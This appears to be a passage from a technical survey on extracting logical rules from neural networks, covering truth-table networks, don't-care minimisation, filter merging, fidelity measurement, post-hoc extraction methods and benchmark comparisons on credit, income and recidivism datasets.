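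The guarantee also extends beyond the training records. A new applicant may have a combination of features that nobody in the training data had, but the rules and the network still give the same answer if every node receives a pattern that occurred in the training data. The risk of a new pattern grows with the number of nodes, and Soegeng's team tried up to 50 per model. If each of 50 nodes had an independent 1 per cent chance of receiving a new pattern, about 40 per cent of new applicants would produce at least one, though many of those applicants would still get the right output.

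The savings are large for nodes with many inputs. The table compares the earlier averages for complete truth tables with the averages when unobserved patterns are left free.

| Inputs k | Literals per node, complete table | Literals per node, unobserved patterns free | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 12% |
| 3 | 3.02 | 2.25 | 25% |
| 4 | 5.57 | 3.40 | 39% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 5.06 | 52% |
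| 6 | 19.24 | 7.13 | 63% |

Larger tables have more patterns that never occur in the data, so the minimiser has more freedom to shorten the rules. The figures do not separate impossible patterns from those that merely failed to occur, so it is unclear how much of the reduction made the rules less exact. In the loan example, impossible patterns accounted for 41 of the 51 literals saved, so most of the reduction did not affect exactness.

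Soegeng and colleagues claim exact fidelity for the shortened rules only on "the observed training distribution". Elsewhere they describe the conversion as exact without that condition, which is true of the complete tables. The shortened rules are guaranteed to match the network only on inputs that give every node a pattern seen in training. A user who needs rules that match everywhere can treat only the impossible patterns as don't-cares and accept longer formulas.

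### Are the shorter rules worse on new data?

A rule that disagrees with the network on those patterns is not necessarily wrong, because the network was not trained on them either. *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020) notes that circuits built from incomplete tables are guaranteed correct only on the specified inputs and may not generalise to others. It compares how the minimiser fills gaps to nearest-neighbour prediction, which gives a new case the answer of similar known cases. In the loan example, the short rule treats the unemployed homeowner like the homeowners in the training data. That may be a reasonable guess about home ownership in general, but it is a bad one if the lender's earlier homeowners were all safe because of their jobs.

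Soegeng and colleagues suggest that freeing unobserved patterns also acts as regularisation. The comparison above measures only complexity, so it does not test this. *ReducedLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a related field, neural networks stored on FPGA chips as lookup tables with 12 or 14 input bits. The method passes the training data through each network and marks every table entry that the data never reaches. It then changes some of those entries so that parts of the table resemble each other and the circuit can store fewer distinct parts.

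Accuracy on the training data cannot change, because all the entries that data uses stay the same. The table below gives test accuracy for the strongest compression setting and for a comparison with random values in the free entries. The jet networks classify particle jets from physics experiments.

| Network | Original | Filled to compress | Filled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets, two layers | 72.525% | 72.525% | 72.494% |
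| Jets, five layers | 74.906% | 74.904% | 74.746% |
| MNIST digits | 95.760% | 95.750% | 95.417% |

Filling the free entries at random lowered MNIST accuracy by 0.34 percentage points. The answer must therefore have changed for at least 34 of the 10,000 test images, so the test data do reach those entries. Accuracy barely fell when the fillings were chosen for compression. Cassidy and colleagues relate this to Occam's razor, because the simpler completion of a table tends to be the one that generalises.

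This is only partly encouraging for TT-Sparse, because Cassidy's team made limited use of the freedom to change entries. Their circuits needed about 5 to 16 per cent fewer components than those from a compression method that changes no entries, while a six-input TT-Sparse node loses nearly two thirds of its literals. Their test data also came from the same source as the training data. A bank that starts lending in a new region could see unfamiliar patterns much more often, and an average over the old population would be a poor guide to how the rules handle those patterns.

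### Merging similar filters

Don't-care patterns shorten individual rules. To reduce the number of rules, Benamira and colleagues look for filters that have learned nearly the same function. Let a be the share of table entries on which two filters agree. Their measure, the truth table correlation, is

TTC = a if a ≥ ½, and a − 1 otherwise.

Identical filters score 1 and opposite filters score −1. The paper computes a as the Hamming distance (the number of positions that differ) between one filter's outputs and the negation of the other's, divided by the number of entries. A program must use that negation in both cases. Without the negation in the first case, identical filters would score 0, and the program would never merge similar filters.

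TT-rules merges two filters if the score is beyond ±0.9. For filters with six inputs, such as those for the Compas criminal-justice data, this allows up to six of the 64 entries to differ. If the filters are similar, the program deletes one and uses the other's output in its place. If they are nearly opposite, it uses the negated output. With outputs y₁ and y₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the contribution w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ becomes

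(w₁ + w₂)y₁ for similar filters, and w₂ + (w₁ − w₂)y₁ for opposite ones.

These replacements are exact only if the filters agree on every possible pattern or disagree on every one. Otherwise the rules stop matching the network, so Benamira and colleagues describe the rules as equivalent to the network only before this step.

The measure can also give a high score to two different rules. Suppose two six-input filters each return 1 for only one input pattern, and those patterns differ. Both filters return 0 for the other 62 of the 64 table entries, so they score 0.97 and the program merges them, even though the two rules never hold for the same person. An ordinary correlation coefficient, which allows for the agreement expected by chance, would be about −0.02. Counting table entries also gives an impossible pattern the same importance as one that describes half the applicants.

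Merging also causes a problem when two similar filters have equal weights with opposite signs. Their contributions cancel except on the few patterns where the filters differ, and those patterns may be why the network has both. Merging them gives a combined weight of zero, which erases this difference.

A stricter test would merge only functions that give identical outputs on all the data. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes merging predicates this way as one step in converting language models that classify tweets by emotion. Such a merge can change outputs only on new inputs. The finished circuits agreed with the original models on only about 70 per cent of test tweets, but the conversion also replaced the attention mechanism and fitted approximate rules to noisy data, so this figure is weak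 evidence about the effect of merging.

### What the two TT-rules steps achieved

Benamira and colleagues report results for impossible patterns and merging together, with complexity again counted in conditions.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Complexity before | Complexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.846 | 0.842 | 909 | 673 |
| Compas | 0.664 | 0.664 | 343 | 155 |
| Diabetes | 0.574 | 0.565 | about 22,000 | about 15,000 |

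They cite these figures as showing that don't-care patterns shorten the rules without reducing accuracy. The combined figures cannot show this, but it is true because the don't-care step is exact on all possible inputs. The losses on Adult and Diabetes must therefore come from merging. They imply that the rules disagree with the network for at least four people in every thousand on Adult and nine in every thousand on Diabetes. The true numbers may be higher, since a merge can correct some errors while introducing others. For the same reason, the unchanged accuracy on Compas does not prove that every prediction stayed the same.

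On Compas, however, merging probably did very little. The models averaged 13 rules both before and after the two steps, so the reduction from 343 conditions to 155 seems to come almost entirely from impossible patterns. The largest relative reduction of the three would then involve no loss of exactness. The Diabetes rules remain far too long to read, even after losing about 7,000 conditions.

### Pruning before extraction

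TT-Sparse's final round of pruning small weights and retraining also shortens the rules by changing the network. Soegeng and colleagues fill in the truth tables after this round, so the extracted rules match the pruned network exactly until any patterns are freed. The rules may not match the network before pruning.

The size of a weight alone does not determine how much removing it changes a node's output. For example, if a node has weights 2, 1 and 0.2 and a bias of −2.9, its total is positive exactly when the first two inputs are both 1. The third input has no effect, so removing it does not change the output. With a bias of −3.1, the node returns 1 only if all three inputs are 1. Removing the third input then lowers the maximum total to −0.1, so the node always returns 0 until retraining adjusts it.

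When a truth table is complete, Quine–McCluskey already drops inputs that don't affect the output, so pruning can shorten the formula further only by changing the function. Each removed input halves the table, and going from six inputs to four reduces the longest possible formula for a TT-Sparse node from 60 literals to 12. Unlike merging filters afterwards, pruning lets the network adapt to the change during retraining. The network's accuracy after pruning also applies to the extracted rules, whereas a merged rule set must be tested separately.

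### Deleting overfitted terms

In their 2022 paper on TTnet, Benamira and colleagues edited the formulas directly, for robustness rather than readability. They suspected that long terms in a DNF indicated overfitting. In a filter with nine inputs, a term with nine literals is true for only one of the 512 patterns, and changing any one bit makes it false.

They measured each term's length as a fraction of the maximum possible length and used a threshold to mark terms for deletion. The text describes marking terms below the threshold, but the reasoning only makes sense for terms above it. They also marked the longest of the remaining terms in each formula, then deleted a random selection of the marked terms without retraining the network.

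The goal was to raise verified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which no permitted change to the pixels can alter the answer. Natural accuracy is accuracy on unchanged images.

| Dataset | Verified before | Verified after | Natural before | Natural after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.93% | 80.36% | 96.79% | 96.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.79% | 23.08% | 31.18% | 31.13% |

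Verified accuracy rose by 43 images on MNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10, out of 10,000 test images in each dataset, while natural accuracy fell by 6 and 5. These gains are small, and the procedure is random. The paper gives one result per dataset, so another random selection might do better or worse.

Deleting a term can only change a filter's output from 1 to 0. If x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃) loses its second term, the outputs for 0010 and 0110 change and the other fourteen stay the same. The edited formulas therefore no longer match the trained network, and any robustness proof based on them applies only to the edited version. The same is true when a person rewrites or adds rules by hand, as Benamira's team later did with an Adult model.

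## Checking that the rules equal the network, and how rules extracted afterwards compare

Merging filters, leaving the output free for unobserved patterns, and editing formulas can all make the rules disagree with the network, so their agreement needs to be measured. The usual measure is fidelity, the percentage of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, the percentage of inputs for which a model gives the correct answer, because both are calculated on the same test set.

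### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose a network and a rule set each classify 900 of 1,000 loan applicants correctly. If 90 of their 100 errors are the same, each has ten errors of its own. They then disagree on 20 applicants, and the fidelity is 98 per cent. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 200 applicants, and the fidelity is 80 per cent. With two classes, the general formula is

disagreements = network's errors + rules' errors − 2 × shared errors.

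The two models' accuracies alone set limits on fidelity, for any number of classes. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the accuracies. It is at most the sum of the error rates, because at least one model is wrong whenever the two disagree.

These limits are useful because many papers report only accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) describes a system that turns a trained network into a logic program. In its best configuration, the network is 96.3 per cent accurate and the extracted rules are 94 per cent accurate, so the fidelity is between 90.3 and 97.7 per cent. The paper presents the rules' accuracy as demonstrating high fidelity, but the rules and the network could disagree on almost one case in ten.

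Papers on rule extraction use "fidelity" in different senses. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) defines it as accuracy measured against the network's predictions. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the word because in the literature it often means agreement with the training data.

### What a high average can hide

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and the rules match the network for only half of these 40 but for everyone else. The overall fidelity is still 98 per cent, but for self-employed applicants the rules predict the network's decision no better than a coin toss.

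Unequal class sizes also inflate the figure. If a network and a rule set each reject 95 per cent of applicants, independently of each other, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of cases. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero here.

A set of clinical experiments shows how much fidelity can vary between groups of patients. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve rules to imitate a small neural network. They start with 100 rule sets, recombine and mutate them for 200 generations, and favour those that most often match the network's answer. In one breast-cancer experiment, they trained the network only on the middle 80 per cent of the data and kept the patients with extreme measurements for a separate test. They report accuracy rather than fidelity, but we can use the limits above to bound the fidelity.

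| Patients | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Implied fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Extreme measurements | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8% to 85.0% |

For ordinary patients the network made no errors, so every error the rules made was also a disagreement with the network. For the other patients, the rules and the network disagreed on at least 15 per cent of cases. The rules were much more accurate than the network for these patients, which Kodavanti and colleagues reasonably count as a success. But the rules are also a poor description of the network, because they don't reproduce many of its mistakes, which a safety reviewer would most want to find.

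*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for rules that describe large pretrained models for tables. A rule must reproduce the model's graded outputs with a correlation of at least 0.85, come within three percentage points of the model's accuracy, and reach a κ of at least 0.8. The researchers also disable the parts of the model that the rule does not mention and check that the rule still matches the model. Without this test, a rule could track the model's outputs while describing a mechanism the model does not use.

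### Checking a truth-table network

Truth-table networks allow a much stronger check, because each filter has few enough inputs to test every input pattern. A program evaluates each finished rule on all 2ⁿ patterns of its n inputs and compares the results with the filter's outputs. For the Adult income network, with 200 possible rules of five inputs each, this takes 6,400 comparisons. Don't-care patterns need a separate list, so that a user can see which patterns' outputs the minimiser was free to change and whether any of those patterns could occur.

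If every rule matches its filter on every row of the truth table, and the connections and final layer are also the same, the rules match the network on every input. The connections and final layer need their own tests. For example, a program might read the bits of each pattern in reverse order. The formula x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃) then becomes x₃ OR (x₁ AND NOT x₀), and the rule "over 34, or university and not married" becomes "married, or male and not over 34". The row comparison misses this error if it uses the same reversed order, and the wrong rule still sounds plausible.

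Comparing complete predictions catches this kind of mistake quickly, since the two rules disagree on ten of the sixteen patterns. The comparison must start from the original records, before encoding, and should cover scores as well as classes, because a missing rule with a small weight may not change any class in the sample. Held-out records test the rules on realistic cases, while random inputs cover unusual combinations. The random inputs must respect the encoding, or the test will include disagreements on impossible records, such as a person born in two countries. If 3,000 random inputs produce no disagreement, the true disagreement rate for inputs drawn in the same way is below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

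A solver can go further and search for an input on which the rules and the network disagree. The program gives the solver two copies of the model with the same input bits, one using the original tables and the other the shortened rules. The program also adds the encoding's constraints and requires the two predictions to differ. If the solver proves that no input meets these conditions, the rules and the network predict the same class for every admissible input. Otherwise it returns an example. For the loan rule in the previous section, which treated unobserved patterns as don't-cares, a search for differing node outputs could return the 30-year-old homeowner with no job and a past default. Other rules may outweigh that difference in the final sum, so node outputs and predictions are worth checking separately. If the final layer has real-valued weights, the solver must handle sums as well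 as logic.

The encoder and the final layer can cause errors even when all the formulas are right. A rule printed as "over 34" may come from a threshold of 34.4, and a missing value may become a 0 in one program and an average in another. Rounding the weights can also change the predicted class, but in a small model a person can check whether it does. The heart-disease model that Soegeng and colleagues print has only 32 possible totals. The one closest to zero is 0.03, for a patient with exercise angina and a flat ST slope who also meets the rule with weight −1.03. That total is the sum of four numbers printed to two decimal places, so rounding shifted it by at most 0.02. The printed weights therefore give the same class as the unrounded ones in all 32 cases. If the weights were rounded to one decimal place, a different total, −0.07, would become an exact tie.

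Li and colleagues ran both complete and partial checks. They compared the output of a logic circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers with the exact product for all 64,516 pairs of finite values and found no mismatch, which proves the circuit correct for those values. They also compared the hardware and software versions of a finished circuit on 1,421 test tweets and again found no mismatch. This is good evidence that the export works, but it covers only those tweets and doesn't show whether the circuit matches the original language model.

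### Fitting rules to a finished network

Post-hoc extraction starts with a network whose neurons usually have too many inputs to enumerate. Pedagogical methods use only the network's outputs, while decompositional methods also use its internal values. TREPAN, a pedagogical method that Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, queries the network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. The simplest version of this approach replaces the true labels in the training data with the network's predictions and trains an ordinary decision tree on the relabeled data.

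DeepRED, from 2016, works backward through the network layer by layer. It first fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the values in the last hidden layer. A branch of that tree might be "h₁ above 0.2, h₂ at most 0.5 and h₃ above 0.1". For each of these three conditions, DeepRED then fits a tree that predicts whether the condition holds from the values one layer below, and repeats this until only input features remain. If each condition turns into four rules, the branch becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

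*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this growth with a method called ECLAIRE. ECLAIRE also fits a tree to each hidden layer, but it translates each branch as a whole. It records whether all three conditions hold for each training example, then fits a single tree that predicts this yes-or-no value directly from the input features. If that tree has four branches ending in "yes", the original branch becomes four rules instead of 64. The rules from all the layers then vote on the answer.

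The team compared ECLAIRE with a simple decision tree trained on the network's outputs and with an updated version of DeepRED. Each cell gives the fidelity and the number of rules.

| Task | Tree on answers | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant features | 53.0%; 1 | 88.1%; 9,150 | 91.4%; 87 |
| Breast tumours, receptor type | 93.0%; 22 | 92.3%; 4,141 | 94.7%; 48 |
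| Breast tumours, tissue type | 89.3%; 13 | 89.3%; 599 | 89.4%; 30 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4%; 58 | 81.0%; 5,143 | 87.4%; 396 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1%; 151 | 86.4%; 263 | 94.6%; 1,485 |
| Letter recognition | 60.3%; 468 | 4.1%; 16,203 | 55.7%; 1,219 |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, although a six-hour limit forced the researchers to prune DeepRED's trees heavily on the largest tasks. On the four tumour and physics tasks, ECLAIRE gained only 0.1 to 2 percentage points of fidelity over the simple tree, and it used two to ten times as many rules. On letter recognition it did worse than the tree until the researchers also let it treat the input features as another layer, which raised its fidelity to 64.7 per cent. Even the best of these rule sets therefore gave a different answer from the network for about a third of the letters, while the network itself recognised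 95 per cent of them.

XOR is the exception because neither of the two relevant features predicts anything by itself. The simple tree found no useful first split, so it produced a single rule with no conditions. ECLAIRE could use the hidden layers, which had already combined the two features. It still needed 87 rules of about three conditions each, whereas a two-layer truth-table filter can express the same function in four literals if training finds the right inputs and thresholds.

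Averages also reveal little on the tissue-type task, where about 91.3 per cent of cases belong to one class. A model that always chose that class would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules, which scored 88.9 per cent. AUC, which is less sensitive to the imbalance, was 88.4 per cent for the network and 77.4 per cent for the rules, so the rules had lost much of the network's ability to rank patients even though their fidelity was close to 90 per cent.

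Evolved rules can be much shorter. In the breast-cancer experiment above, Kodavanti and colleagues obtained 39 conditions on average when they selected only for agreement with the network, and 1.5 when they also rewarded brevity. Both versions matched the network on 94.7 per cent of the ordinary patients. One or two comparisons were evidently enough to reproduce most of the network's behaviour on these patients, and the extra conditions did not help with the remaining 5 per cent.

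### Truth tables built from observed cases

Some explanation methods use truth tables without enumerating every row. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) train a network on named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, each with a value between 0 and 1. A penalty during training pushes the network to rely on only a few concepts for each class. The program then drops the least relevant concepts, rounds the others to 0 or 1, and records one table row per example with the network's rounded answer. The rows with answer 1 supply the terms of a DNF, which the program adds in order of frequency as long as they improve the formula's accuracy on validation data.

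Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that an empirical truth table can have repeated rows and missing ones. With three concepts, a complete truth table has eight rows. An empirical table from 1,000 examples has 1,000 rows, which may cover only six of the eight patterns. Repeated rows can also contradict each other. For example, two birds with values of 0.6 and 0.9 for the same concept both get a 1 in the table, but the network receives the original values and may give different answers. If it does, no Boolean formula over the rounded concepts can match both answers. This cannot happen in a truth-table filter, because the filter itself receives only bits.

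The measured fidelity depends heavily on the task. It was 79.1 per cent for predicting whether intensive-care patients recover, 90.9 per cent for classifying countries as electoral democracies, 99.6 per cent for deciding whether a recognised digit is odd or even, and 99.9 per cent for identifying 200 bird species. An earlier method, the ψ network, reached 52 to 77 per cent on the same tasks. The bird figure needs some caution because, if it is an average over separate yes-or-no questions for each species, a formula that always answers "no" would score around 99.5 per cent.

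The circuits that Shi, Shih and colleagues compile from finished networks, described earlier, match those networks exactly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which proposes networks that one can read directly as formulas of many-valued logic, therefore goes too far in claiming that post-hoc extraction always leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". The gap comes from approximating a network, which is unavoidable only if the network is too large or its internal values too varied for an exact method.

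### Converting a pretrained language model

Li and colleagues, whose emotion classifiers were discussed earlier under merging, released the most ambitious recent conversion in November 2026. They converted every block of two pretrained models, DistilGPT2 and BERT-base, including attention, the mechanism that determines which other words a model uses when it processes a word.

Attention is difficult to tabulate because it multiplies two values that both change with the input. The researchers replace each value with a short code, so the product becomes a table of a few hundred entries, which they can minimise exactly. Each word then either selects another word or does not, whereas the original model assigns graded weights. In one version the circuit selects the words with the highest scores, and in the other it applies a learned rule. Further rules, fitted to the training tweets with some tolerance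 for noise, determine each word's state in the next block. Finally, the conditions that hold add whole-number votes for each emotion.

Conversion runs from the last block to the first. After each replacement, the remaining neural part trains again to adapt to the fixed circuit above it. For comparison, the researchers fitted a bag-of-words model, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order.

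| Model | Accuracy | Agreement, test tweets | Agreement, tweets from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 74.7% | – | – |
| Circuit, highest scores | 66.5% | 69.5% | 62.1% |
| Circuit, learned rule | 57.4% | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% | 42.8% |
| BERT-base | 77.8% | – | – |
| Circuit, highest scores | 70.0% | 71.1% | 59.1% |
| Circuit, learned rule | 63.7% | 64.2% | 48.6% |
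| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.0% | 46.3% |

The better DistilGPT2 circuit is 8 percentage points less accurate than the original model but disagrees with it on 30 per cent of the test tweets. Across all the test tweets, it matches the model only about 4 points more often than the bag of words does. The lead grows to 19 points on tweets from other tasks, so the circuit seems to have captured something of how the model works beyond the weights of individual words. But it contains about 240,000 literals, so it would be hard to read as a whole even if it matched the model perfectly.

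A partly converted model can lose fidelity without losing any accuracy. When one to three of DistilGPT2's six blocks were replaced, accuracy rose slightly, from 74.7 to between 75.2 and 75.7 per cent, but agreement with the original model fell to between 82 and 91 per cent.

The circuit is meant mainly to run in place of the network on cheap, fast hardware, and the researchers fitted it only to training tweets that the original model classified correctly. In a single-run comparison using the higher-scoring DistilGPT2 circuit, this restriction raised agreement with the model on test tweets from 67.9 to 69.2 per cent, apparently because a small circuit gains little from being fitted to a large model's individual errors.

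### Learning the logic before building the network

The conversion can also run in the opposite direction. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, September 2026) describes a method that learns a logic circuit from data and then builds a neural network that computes exactly the same function.

Their algorithm, MACCHIATO, first estimates the influence of each input bit by finding pairs of training examples that differ only in that bit and counting how often their answers differ too. It keeps up to K of the most influential bits and builds a truth table over them. Each pattern in the table gets the majority answer of its examples, while ties and unseen patterns become don't-cares. Espresso, a fast minimisation program that does not guarantee the shortest result, turns the table into an OR of ANDs.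 The algorithm then chooses influential bits again and learns a second formula that predicts which examples the first formula gets wrong. Joining the two formulas with XOR reverses the first answer wherever the second formula predicts an error. The experiments allow up to 20 such stages.

Building the network then requires no training. If s is the number of true inputs among r bits, then

AND = ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r), and OR = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

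For three inputs, AND gives 0 − 0 = 0 when two are true and 1 − 0 = 1 when all three are. XOR of two inputs is ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of true inputs, and it gives 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2. A network built from these pieces matches the circuit on every binary input, so its fidelity is 100 per cent by construction.

The paper states that this guarantee does not cover inputs between 0 and 1, that further training can break it, and that it does not mean the circuit has learned the right function. The paper tests the last point on randomly generated Boolean functions, against networks of the same depth and hidden width trained by gradient descent.

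| Input bits | Relevant bits | Training examples | Bits per stage | Circuit accuracy | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 12 | 8 | 1,000 | 6 | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| 23 | 8 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 20 | 8 | all 1,048,576 patterns | 6 | 91.8% | 100% |

The circuit does very well when one stage can hold all the relevant bits. Otherwise it can fall far behind, and in the last row it gets 8 per cent of the patterns wrong even though it was given the entire truth table. The trained network was more accurate in seven of the eleven settings. All the tasks are synthetic, so they show little about how the method would perform on loan or hospital records. The circuit may also be hard to read, because a change in any one stage's output reverses the final answer, so a reader has to evaluate every stage.

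### Exact rules or the original model

Truth-table networks and MACCHIATO impose restrictions before or during training, which can lower accuracy or enlarge the rule set. Soegeng and colleagues compared TT-Sparse with TabM, a strong tabular neural network that does not convert into rules. TabM scored higher on 19 of the 28 datasets, TT-Sparse on eight, and they tied on one. The difference was often small, but on a dataset of forest types TabM had an AUC of 0.980 against 0.855 for TT-Sparse, which also needed 194 literals. Post-hoc extraction leaves the original network and its accuracy intact, but the extracted rules can match the network less closely.

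The fidelity figures above support Cynthia Rudin's argument for choosing a transparent model wherever possible. Soegeng and colleagues add that explanations of an opaque model may not reflect how it decides. An explanation that always agrees with the network can replace it, but with one that disagrees on one case in ten, a user will sometimes rely on a false account of a decision.

The usual argument for extracting rules afterwards is that a network may already exist and be worth keeping. Kodavanti and colleagues add that the original training data may no longer be available for training an interpretable model. To simulate this, they drew random values within each feature's range and evolved rules from the network's outputs. These rules were 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary patients than rules evolved on real records. Random values include combinations that no patient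 has, and the network's outputs for these are largely arbitrary, so some of the rules' conditions describe behaviour that does not matter.

Past decisions are a stronger reason to explain an existing network. If a bank's network rejected an applicant last year, an investigator cannot use a new transparent model to explain why, even if it is more accurate. The investigator needs rules that describe the old network, and needs to know their fidelity for similar applicants. For future decisions, the bank can use the rules instead of the network, and their accuracy and fairness then matter much more than their fidelity.

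A bank could also train a truth-table network on the old network's outputs. The extracted rules would match the truth-table network exactly, but the bank would still have to measure how closely they match the old network, as with any other post-hoc method.

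## Results on credit, income and justice data

Rules that match a network exactly predict no better than the network. Researchers have mostly measured the accuracy of truth-table networks on public datasets about loans, income and reoffending, which let them compare these networks with older rule learners.

### The tasks and the tests

The table gives the number of records that each team used.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | TT-rules (2023) | TT-Sparse (2026) |
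|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | whether a home-equity borrower falls seriously behind on payments | 10,459 | not used |
| Card default | whether a credit-card customer defaults | not used | 13,272 |
| German credit | whether an applicant is a good or bad risk | not used | 1,000 |
| Adult | whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | 48,842 | 48,842 |
| Compas | whether a defendant reoffends | 6,172 | 4,966 |
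| California Housing | house prices in a district | 20,640 | 20,640 |

For TT-rules, Benamira and colleagues split each dataset five times into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, and averaged the results. On Compas they kept only the model with the best test accuracy, which biases the result upwards.

Soegeng and colleagues were more careful with TT-Sparse. They set aside a fifth of each dataset, chose the settings on the remaining data, retrained the model and then tested it, using five random seeds. However, their main results are for the configuration that best balanced performance and complexity, and they give no formula for weighing one against the other.

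They also used versions of the card-default and Compas data with equal numbers in each class. This hardly affects AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks people, but it changes the predicted probabilities. The original card dataset has 30,000 customers, of whom 6,636 defaulted. A model trained on equal classes gives a customer with a total of zero a 50 per cent chance of default. To correct for the true default rate, a lender would have to add ln(6,636/23,364) = −1.26 to every total, which lowers that customer's probability to 22 per cent.

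### TT-rules and an older method

The strongest competing method to TT-rules in 2023 was the generalised linear rule model (GLRM), published in 2019. Like TT-rules, it adds up weighted rules, but each of its rules is a single AND of conditions. It starts with a few rules and repeatedly searches for another that would improve the model.

Benamira and colleagues also tested ordinary decision trees, RIPPER, which grows and prunes rules greedily, and ORS, which optimises a whole set of rules. The table gives accuracy, then complexity. The large TT-rules model has real-valued weights and the compact one has sparse binary weights.

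| Method | HELOC | Adult | Compas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLRM | 0.732; 104 | 0.852; 23 | 0.685; 20 |
| TT-rules, large | 0.733; 103,763 | 0.851; 22,896 | 0.687; 4,893 |
| TT-rules, compact | 0.727; 574 | 0.842; 673 | 0.664; 155 |
| ORS | 0.704; 1,888 | 0.844; 747 | 0.670; 460 |
| RIPPER | 0.691; 792 | 0.833; 14,154 | 0.560; 576 |
| Decision tree | 0.709; 9,522 | 0.837; 316,410 | 0.673; 12,090 |

The large TT-rules model and GLRM are about equally accurate. The lead of 0.002 on Compas is small enough to have come from choosing the model on the test data. On all three datasets, GLRM is far simpler than the large model, and both simpler and more accurate than the compact one. Benamira and colleagues concede that GLRM offers the better trade-off, and suggest that future versions of TT-rules could look for useful combinations of features as GLRM does. They also note that GLRM does not handle more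 than two classes and failed to converge on their gene datasets.

GLRM's HELOC model has 104 rules and a complexity of 104, so each rule must be a single condition. The model is essentially a scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for individual facts about an applicant. The large TT-rules model could combine conditions in complicated ways, but its accuracy was only 0.001 higher, well within the variation between splits. Combining features evidently adds little on this dataset.

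Some of the complexity figures are doubtful. The decision tree for Adult has 398 rules, one for each leaf, and a reported complexity of 316,410. A binary tree with 398 leaves has 795 nodes, and 398 × 795 = 316,410, so the calculation seems to have counted the entire tree once for every leaf. The Compas figure follows the same pattern (78 × 155 = 12,090). A path through the Adult tree can test each of the 100 binary features at most once, so the true total cannot exceed 39,800.

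The complexity figure for the large TT-rules model on Adult may also be too high. It averages 79.5 conditions per rule. The only Adult network the paper describes has five-input filters, whose formulas can have at most 80 conditions, and only parity functions need that many. Either the large model used bigger filters, or its complexity figure is close to a worst-case estimate rather than a count of the shortened formulas. GLRM's advantage over this model may therefore be smaller than a factor of a thousand. The problem does not affect the comparison with the compact model, where GLRM's rules are still 29 times simpler.

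### An implausible result on house prices

Benamira and colleagues report their best result for TT-rules on California Housing, where TT-rules had a root-mean-square error of 0.394, against 0.425 for GLRM, 0.492 for a deep neural network, 0.514 for a single decision tree and 0.532 for XGBoost. XGBoost combines many decision trees and normally beats a single tree comfortably, so its higher error here suggests a problem with the comparison.

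The problem probably comes from an earlier paper, *Neural Additive Models*, in which Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) introduced a network that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the results. They tested it on the same housing data.

| Method | Error in the 2020 paper | Error in the TT-rules paper |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.728 ± 0.015 | 0.728 ± 0.015 |
| Single decision tree | 0.720 ± 0.006 | 0.514 ± 0.017 |
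| Neural additive model | 0.562 ± 0.007 | 0.562 ± 0.007 |
| XGBoost | 0.532 ± 0.014 | 0.532 ± 0.014 |
| Deep neural network | 0.492 ± 0.009 | 0.492 ± 0.009 |

Four of the five results are identical, including the variation between runs. Benamira's team therefore seems to have copied those four and run the tree, GLRM and TT-rules itself, perhaps with different data preparation or different units. Prices in this dataset are in units of $100,000, with a standard deviation of about 1.15. If the new runs predicted prices divided by that standard deviation, their errors would look 13 per cent smaller than in the original units. Converting them back would raise TT-rules' error to 0.45 and the tree's to 0.59, which would put the tree behind XGBoost again.

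The group's later results make the 2023 figures look even stranger. On California Housing, Soegeng and colleagues report an R² of 0.710 for TT-Sparse, 0.701 for RuleFit, 0.547 for GLRM and 0.843 for the neural network TabM. These correspond to errors of about 0.62, 0.63, 0.78 and 0.46, in units of $100,000. If the 2023 figures were right, TT-rules would be far more accurate than its successor and at least as good as TabM, which is hard to believe. GLRM's error also nearly doubled between the two papers, ending up higher than that of plain linear regression in 2020. The 2023 lead is therefore very weak evidence, and the 2026 comparison may understate what GLRM can do.

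### TT-Sparse and its rivals

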